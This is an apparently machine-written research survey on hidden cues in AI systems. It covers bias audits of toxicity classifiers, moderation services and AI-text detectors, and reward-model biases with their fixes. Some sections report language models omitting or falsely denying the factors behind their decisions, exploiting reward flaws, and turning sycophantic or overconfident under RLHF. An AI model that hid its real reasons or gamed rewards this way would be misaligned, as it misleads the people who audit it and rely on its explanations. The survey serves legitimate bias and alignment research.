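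*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes factors that might matter, such as an applicant's gender or tone. It then writes two versions of each input, one with the factor and one without, and the model under test decides on both.

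Let n₊ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the factor, and n₋ the number in which it accepts only the version without. A factor with no effect should change decisions equally often in each direction, which McNemar's test checks by computing

z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋)

The system reports a factor if the difference is significant after correcting for the number of factors tested and the factor appears as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the model's responses where the decision changed.

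The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every gender effect they reported favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. QwQ-32B accepted 4 percentage points more job candidates when the CV showed stronger Spanish, although the job description didn't mention the language. Two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. For two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and decided that creditworthiness outweighed them in the other.

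These are average effects, and no single pair proves that religion changed a decision. Decisions change in both directions, partly by chance, and most applicants would get the same result either way. The edits may also change more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors for this reason, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some flawed edits may have passed.

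The system may also miss false denials, which are worse than omissions. If a model writes that ethnicity is "not a factor", the system counts ethnicity as mentioned and may drop it, even if it affected the decision. This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which often mentions applicants' backgrounds and sometimes calls them irrelevant.

To check the method, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to secretly favour certain factors. The method found 85 per cent of these biases and correctly excluded every bias the model had been told to state openly. This shows that the method can work, though instructed biases may be easier to find than those learned in training.

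Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make it more likely to mention such factors. On the loan task, QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases as a comparable model without that training. Models can also be trained directly to disclose what influenced them. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues tried Verbalization Finetuning, which teaches models to say when they are exploiting a flaw in how they are rewarded. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the method's tests closely resemble its training examples, so it is unclear whether models would also disclose other influences.

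### What an omission proves

Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards from reasoning that carries out the computation. If a model needs to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem, those results must affect its answer, and a reader can check them. Models may also acknowledge hints more often on harder problems. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that they did so most often on two demanding sets of mathematics problems.

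Arcuschin and colleagues reply that even when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning may leave out some of what the model used. The argument is also least useful for the tasks where researchers have found most secondary signals. BERT can label a review or a pair of sentences without generating any text, so a larger model probably doesn't need written reasoning for such tasks either.

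Zaman and Srivastava defend chain-of-thought more broadly. They argue that an explanation is a compressed account of a complicated computation, so leaving out a hint may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful. To test this, they separated two ways in which a hint can raise the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

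indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, in cases where that reasoning didn't mention the hint. If p is 10 per cent at first, 25 per cent when only the question changes and 30 per cent when only the reasoning changes, the direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 20. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three question sets, so the reasoning did help to produce the answer.

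This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the model's answer. But it doesn't help a reader find the hint, because the reader can't tell from the argument that a hint shaped it.

Asking a model repeatedly may reveal a hint that a single explanation leaves out. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 16 explanations per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent for the other two small models. More samples made little difference for hints in metadata or marked with black squares. The 90 per cent figure may be too high, because only 36 per cent of the explanations that their automatic judge flagged cited the hint. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of explanations, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. The flat results for the other hints suggest that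 false alarms were rare there, but they could be more common for the professor's opinion.

Unless someone has tested the model by changing the input, an explanation that omits "ambiance" is almost no evidence of whether the model relied on the word. If adding or removing the word reliably changes the prediction, the explanation is incomplete, though the reasons it does give may also have mattered. An explanation that names the word is more useful because it gives the developer a specific cue to test, but finding out whether the word affects the score still requires editing the reviews.

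## Audits of classifiers that judge people's writing

Websites use text classifiers to decide which comments to publish, and teachers use them to decide which essays look machine-written. If a secondary signal is more common in writing by or about one group, most of the errors affect that group. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so auditors compare error rates between groups. For a comment filter, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful comments that it misses.

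Unequal error rates don't prove that a classifier relies on a bad cue. Suppose a classifier gives a 60 per cent chance of being toxic to 50 of 100 comments about one group and 10 of 100 about another, and no chance to the rest. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right, so that in both groups 60 per cent of the comments with the higher score are toxic and none of the others are. A website that removes everything above 50 per cent will remove 20 of the 70 harmless comments about the first group (29 per cent) but only 4 of the 94 about the second (4 per cent). The classifier could produce this result without using either group's name, so to show reliance, an auditor still has to change the text and see whether the score changes.

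### Identity words

Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, noticed that their early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled toxic or not. They counted how often identity words occurred in the toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below is calculated from their counts, assuming that 9.6 per cent of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set.

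| Word | Share of toxic comments with it | Share of all comments with it | Comments with it that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | about 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | about 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | about 9% |

"Gay" predicted toxicity in these comments much as "ambiance" predicted praise in the restaurant reviews. To test whether the classifier relied on such words, Dixon and colleagues put 51 of them into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Because the templates are the same for every word, differences in error between words must come from the words themselves. The researchers summed these differences over the identity words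 t:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false-positive rate on all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on those containing word t.

To reduce the disparity, they added 4,620 almost certainly harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the over-represented words. They matched these to the comments by length, since toxic comments tend to be short. The equality difference fell from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. A sum over 51 words can't exceed 51 in one run, so the totals presumably cover all ten runs of each model. If so, the average difference per word fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, and most of the disparity remained.

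Dixon and colleagues distinguish such a bias from its effect on people, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If the website deletes high-scoring comments, it silences people who write about being gay. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same people's comments may be published first.

### African American English

A classifier can also pick up signals from how people write. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, labelled by crowd workers. They used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

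They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on held-out tweets in AAE and in what they call White-aligned English. The third column gives false positives for "offensive" in the smaller collection and for "abusive" in the larger one. The last column gives the share of tweets with some other label that the classifier labeled "none".

| Collection and dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly "offensive" or "abusive" | Wrongly "none" |
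|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Smaller, White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Larger, AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Larger, White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, even though it classified almost half of the inoffensive ones as offensive. This is possible only if at least 88 per cent of the AAE tweets in the test data were labelled "offensive". Comparing accuracy by group would therefore have made the classifier appear to favour AAE.

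Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on 56 million other tweets. On average, it gave tweets in AAE a 38.7 per cent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 per cent for tweets in White-aligned English. The researchers acknowledge that these tweets had no toxicity labels, so treating the difference as bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Their dialect estimates are also open to question, as *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes recognising dialect from writing as tricky and contested. But the average probability also differed among Twitter users who had stated their race, at 20.0 per cent for African American authors and 13.5 per cent for White authors.

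Some of the bias comes from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators, three quarters of them White, whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the annotators answered "yes" for 42.5 per cent of tweets in African American English. This fell to 33.1 per cent when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. The annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment doesn't establish which answers were right, but it shows that a label can depend on what the annotator knows about the author, information the classifier isn't given.

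In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as more racist. The annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of these posts, so recruiting a more racially mixed group might not correct the labels.

Most of this evidence concerns unequal error, but Sap and colleagues also give two pairs of sentences with similar meanings. In one pair, Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent. The score depends on the wording, but the difference may be due to a mild swear word rather than the dialect itself.

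In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to fix the problem with adversarial training. They report a substantially lower false-positive rate on AAE with little loss in performance. But if the human labels contain the bias that Sap and colleagues found, a classifier that corrects it will score worse when measured against those labels.

### CivilComments and the worst group

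Template sentences are controlled but artificial. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released a large set of real online comments that crowd workers had labeled with the identities mentioned. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes CivilComments-WILDS, a benchmark of 450,000 comments with annotations of this kind. The worst-group figures now reported for many repair methods come from this benchmark.

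The benchmark's 16 groups are the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. A model that never flagged a comment would be right about every comment in the eight non-toxic groups and wrong about every comment in the eight toxic ones, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Developers therefore can't raise worst-group accuracy just by flagging fewer comments.

In a comparison of training methods in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training had the highest average accuracy but the lowest accuracy on the worst group, meaning the group of comments that a model classifies least accurately. This group is often made up of harmless comments. One model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classified only 44.0 per cent of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and flagged the other 56 per cent as toxic. Repairs help only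 partly, and Ravuru and Srivastava's best worst-group accuracy with BERT was about 72 per cent.

*WILDS* interprets a high worst-group accuracy as a sign that the model doesn't associate identities with toxicity. This is reasonable but indirect, because a low score can also mean that comments about one group are harder to judge. The benchmark also records which groups a comment mentions but not who wrote it, so a model could score well and still penalise comments written in African American English.

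### Moderation systems in use

Many websites buy moderation as a service, sending each comment to a company's model and getting scores back. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five such services in 2024. The services differed greatly in their errors. The table shows results on Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit language, and on ToxiGen, a partly synthetic collection of implicit hate speech.

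| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 75.4% |

Errors also varied by group. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400.

Because such comparisons depend on correct labels and equally difficult texts for each group, Hartmann and colleagues also replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the dominant term. Terms for Latinx people mostly scored lower than their counterparts. Swapping identity terms had no large effect on the scores from Google's service, even though it had very high false-positive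 rates for texts about Muslims. The researchers suspect that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", caused the false positives, which an auditor with only the error rates would probably have blamed on the identity terms.

They also used SHAP, an attribution method, to highlight words in texts the services had misclassified, and two of the researchers sorted 928 false positives by apparent cause. Neutral sentences flagged only for an identity word ranged from 6 per cent of the causes recorded for Perspective to 27 per cent of those for Microsoft. The coders thought some of the supposedly harmless texts were in fact hateful, up to 13 per cent in Perspective's case. Because they applied SHAP only to mistakes, it is unclear whether the same words would also stand out in correct decisions.

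*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services and found that they wrongly flagged identity-related text more often than other text. The type of error also differed by group. The services were more likely to flag text about disability as related to self-harm or health, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that they gave the same sentence markedly different scores, especially when it mentioned certain groups. Whether a website blocks a writer's text may therefore depend on which moderation system it uses.

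Newer systems use language models, and some still make the mistake Dixon and colleagues described. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a person writes that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the sentence, but Gemma-2-9B did not.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. It used harmless examples that resemble hate speech on the surface, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and hateful examples that contain no slurs or swearing. The last two columns give the AUC for ranking hateful examples above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. The keyword list and the human annotators don't give scores, so their entries are the average of accuracy on the two kinds of example.

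| System | Harmless flagged, English | Hateful missed, English | Ranking, English | Ranking, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
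| Native-speaking annotators | | | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The larger language models did much better in English but barely better in Arabic. The keyword list flagged only 4.3 per cent of the harmless Arabic examples, because it matched few Arabic words, and it missed every hateful one. An audit that counted only false positives would have ranked Arabic speakers among the best-treated groups.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems classify text largely by its surface form. The results are consistent with this conclusion, but the hateful and harmless examples aren't matched pairs, so the test measures how well a system separates them, not which features it uses. The last three systems were also designed to screen requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

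Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to classify because the same word can be an attack or a sign of friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that the author belonged to the group. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, it was negative for nearly every system. About 59 per cent of the uses were reclaimed. Only two systems were right more often than a program that always answers "reclaimed", and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

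A system that takes its policy from a prompt is easy to modify. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to generally lower scores, not to better interpretation of the posts. That seems a little harsh, since the probability fell about twice as much for reclaimed uses as for derogatory ones, but the change would also let some real attacks through.

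### Detectors of machine-written text

A student can be marked down if a program wrongly flags their essay as machine-written. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on essays written by people. They used 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Liang's doctoral thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives the exact figures for the TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22 per cent of them. Of the 91 essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly.

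The researchers' explanation is that non-native writers tend to use more predictable words. Perplexity measures this predictability with a language model that assigns a probability p to each of a text's n words, given the words before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce probable words, so their texts usually have low perplexity, which a detector can use as a sign of machine writing. The 18 TOEFL essays that all the detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

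This is only a correlation, and the two sets of essays differ in topic, setting and the writers' ages as well as in native language. Liang and colleagues therefore also had ChatGPT edit the essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and more of the American essays after it simplified their vocabulary.

The TOEFL result is better evidence than the result for the simplified American essays. ChatGPT had rewritten part of each American essay, so a detector that flagged one might have been correctly detecting ChatGPT's work. That can't explain the TOEFL result, because ChatGPT had rewritten part of those essays too, and the detectors became less likely to flag them. Word choice evidently affects the detectors' decisions, though ChatGPT may have changed more than the vocabulary.

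The detectors were also easy to evade. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write college application essays and then to make them more literary, the highest detection rate fell from 100 per cent to 13 per cent. A detector could therefore flag a student who writes plainly but miss one who has ChatGPT write an essay and then revise it.

The 61 per cent figure comes from detectors of early 2023 and doesn't describe current products. But surface features such as sentence length still predict the label on the detection benchmarks described earlier, so newer detectors could have learned them too. An auditor could test whether a current detector still disadvantages non-native writers by comparing its results on essays by native and non-native writers, written on the same topics and under the same conditions.

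### When a correlated feature is evidence

One can argue that a classifier should use whatever helps it predict. If more than half of the comments with the word "gay" are toxic, a moderator short of time might sensibly look at those first. Even Gardner and colleagues accept the use of such correlations when only accurate labels matter. A classifier that ignores identity words might also miss abuse, which would harm the people that ignoring those words was meant to protect.

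The word "gay" occurs in so many toxic comments largely because people use it to attack others. A classifier that learns this correlation and flags harmless comments silences the targets of the abuse. A harmless comment also doesn't become more toxic because strangers have used the same word as an insult. For Dixon and colleagues' classifier, at least, weakening the association barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments. In that case, the argument for using the word as evidence of toxicity is weak, except perhaps for choosing which comments a person reviews first.

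Slurs are different, because replacing a slur with a neutral word often changes whether a post is hateful. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the slur is often necessary for the label but not sufficient. A classifier shouldn't ignore slurs, but it also needs information about who is speaking to whom, which the text alone may not provide.

Predictable wording is evidence of machine writing, but its strength depends on the writer. Suppose that 10 per cent of the essays in a class are machine-written and a detector catches all of them. If it also flags 61 per cent of the human-written essays, only about 15 per cent of the flagged essays will be machine-written. In a class where it flags only 1 per cent of the human-written essays, about 92 per cent of the flagged essays will be. A school would therefore need to know the false-positive rate for students like its own to judge how much suspicion a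 flag justifies.

In a test by Arcuschin and colleagues, stronger Spanish on a CV made QwQ-32B more likely to accept a job candidate. Spanish is useful in many jobs, but it can also be a proxy for ethnicity, so whether it should affect the decision depends on the job.

Removing such a proxy doesn't necessarily help the group concerned. Marks and colleagues tested their repaired profession classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, but where most nurses are women, gender helps predict who is a nurse, and removing it can lower overall accuracy. In the surgeons' biographies described earlier, masking gendered words narrowed the gap mainly by lowering accuracy for women.

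## Reward models that score style instead of quality

Unlike a classifier's score, a reward model's score affects future texts as well as what happens to existing ones, because developers train other language models to produce responses that score highly.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

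P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A reward model is trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the response the annotator chose. Suppose it scores a long response 2 and a short one 1. It predicts a 73 per cent chance that the annotator prefers the long response. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the long response and 1.31 if not. If annotators choose the longer response more often than not, for whatever reason, the model can lower its loss by adding points for length.

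In the second stage, a language model learns to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. The ideal result of this training is

new probability of a response ∝ (old probability) × exp(r / β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the long and short answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.25, the long one becomes exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the short one. A predicted preference of 73 per cent has become a habit of writing the long answer 98 per cent of the time. A review classifier that relies on "ambiance" makes mistakes only on the reviews it receives, but a language model in training can add the rewarded feature to everything it writes.

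Length is the best-known case, and most later work cites *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024). According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), reward models tend to score longer responses higher whether or not they are more helpful, and language models trained on those scores often become needlessly wordy. Developers have since tried to remove this preference from their training data, but UNMASK still found length and formatting cues in the RewardBench 2 comparisons.

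### Long answers to school mathematics

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for such cues. Four are recent models built on Llama or Qwen language models, three from the Skywork series and one from AllenAI. The fifth, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

For the length test, the researchers had a small Llama model solve a set of school mathematics problems 100 times each. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, then had the model rewrite the correct one at greater length. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose rewrites 477. A reward model that ignores length should score the verbose rewrite above the incorrect solution as often as it does the original correct solution.

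| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance unless the correct answer was also by far the longest. The four newer models favored shorter answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to discourage length. A padded solution to a simple problem arguably deserves a slightly lower score, but it shouldn't score below a wrong one.

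When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same general instruction, three of the four newer reward models still gave slightly higher scores to longer ones. The length penalty in the table may therefore be specific to mathematics, or to this kind of rewriting.

The last column shows the results of a correction by projection along the difference between the average final-layer activations for verbose and concise answers. Accuracy on verbose answers rose for all four newer models, though the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be significant. For the DeBERTa model, the correction removed the bias, but the corrected model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

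### Hedging and answer position

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat uncertainty by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged incorrect one, and a direct incorrect one last.

None of the five reward models did this reliably. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Given two versions of the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher only 0.7 per cent of the time. A language model trained on these scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

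Removing one direction, computed from hedged and direct versions of the same answers, brought the loss of accuracy to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. It also made the scores for hedging depend more on the answer. Before this correction, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, even on questions where it ranked a wrong answer first. Afterwards, it scored the direct version higher 65 per cent of the time on questions where it ranked the correct answer first, and 34 per cent of the time on the others.

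A related test shows that the confidence directions can also carry useful information. The researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to answers and measured the correlation between the rating that received the highest reward and whether the reward model could identify the right answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged at 0.35.

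The position of the correct answer in a list of choices also affected accuracy. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which the correction reduced to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation was 7.6 points before the correction and 7.7 after.

### Agreement and familiar phrasing

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position low-complexity biases because removing a direction or two corrects much of the bias. They consider two other biases resistant to this correction.

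Researchers tested reward models for sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to questions that the models got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement highest in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this in some tests, but usually had a drawback. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on one collection of reasoning tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, but agreement with correct suggestions, on questions that the model otherwise got wrong, also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent.

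This result is almost inevitable, because agreement is good when the user is right and bad when the user is wrong, and a correction that lowers the reward for all agreement treats both cases the same way. Length was easier to correct in the mathematics test because the researchers had designed the test so that length was always irrelevant.

The other supposedly resistant bias is towards the style of particular language models. For each of ten models m, the researchers measured how typical a response y to a prompt x is of that model:

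s(m) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

They subtracted the median s of the other nine models from each model's s, then correlated the difference with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for each reward model, with a maximum of 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But they did not rewrite the responses to change the style while keeping the content, so the text to which this model assigns a high probability may just be better.

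The evidence that a single direction can't capture style is also thin. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect each bias from the activations, removed one direction and retrained them. The AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style, and from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54 for position, which they class as low-complexity. The ranges for the two biases overlap.

### Penalising length and getting overconfidence

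Successfully correcting a reward model's bias toward one cue can still make the language model worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that cues such as length, confidence and agreement are correlated, so a language model that can no longer raise its score through one may do so through another.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to maximise the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty for length:

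reward = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). As λ increased, the results changed as follows.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

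Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that score would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less certain that a shift towards confidence caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedges take up words and that reward models score their absence as confidence, so under a length penalty, dropping hedges raises the reward in two ways. But stated confidence rose by only four points, while trivia accuracy fell by fifteen. The shorter responses may instead have left out reasoning that helped the model find the answer. Repeating the experiment with a reward model corrected for hedging would help separate these explanations.

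The same paper explains why ordinary tests of a reward model can miss this. A typical correction estimates how strongly the score depends on length in a fixed set of responses and subtracts that amount, so the dependence in that set becomes zero by construction. But the language model then writes different responses, in which length and the other cues may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model, with identical results on the fixed set, can lead to a real improvement, a substituted bias or an overcorrection, depending on the language model trained with it. Knowing the true quality of every response in the fixed set would not help. A developer has to examine what the trained model writes and measure more than the cue the correction targeted.

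The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. None of the 30 published corrections in their survey included enough information to rule out a substituted bias, which suggests that few people would have noticed one.

A correction by Huang and colleagues estimates a curve relating reward to length and subtracts it. In a retest over responses to many prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But RLHF and similar methods compare responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four newer reward models gave lower scores to longer responses after the correction. One possible reason is that some prompts call for both longer and better answers, so a curve fitted across prompts subtracts too much within each one. When the AllenAI model picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the correction lowered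 its accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

On the same test, Fein and colleagues' projection barely changed the accuracy of the newer models. Average accuracy over the five reward models rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, almost entirely because the DeBERTa model improved from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent.

### Editing the reward model as it scores

Two other corrections from 2026 change a reward model's activations while it processes a response, without retraining the model. They use different methods to identify what to change.

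Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, wanted to remove a preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with the markup and one without, and used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. They looked for features that were stronger with Markdown by a large and consistent amount:

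score of a feature = (average difference) / (variance of the difference)

Both quantities are first rescaled to between 0 and 1. The ten features with the highest scores are then set to zero whenever the reward model processes a response. Most of the strongest candidates were in the network's second to fourth layers, where one would expect information about punctuation and markup.

Shinoda and colleagues instead looked for neurons whose activations correlate with any of five cues: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They replaced each such neuron's activation with its median m*, so that it contributes the same amount to every response, and compared

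r(response 1, m*) − r(response 2, m*)

They describe this as estimating a causal effect. The comparison does hold the chosen neurons fixed, but they were selected by correlation alone. If longer responses in the sample also tended to be more informative, some of those neurons may respond to information. The matched pairs in *SteerRM* avoid this problem for Markdown.

Both groups used RM-Bench, in which the better response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy on Hard pairs rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, while overall performance held steady. The overall score is the average of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores, so if it did not change, accuracy must have fallen on Easy pairs, Normal pairs or both.

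Shinoda and colleagues tested two reward models and compared their method with a simple length penalty and with the correction by Huang and colleagues.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, Huang and colleagues | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
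| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, Huang and colleagues | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

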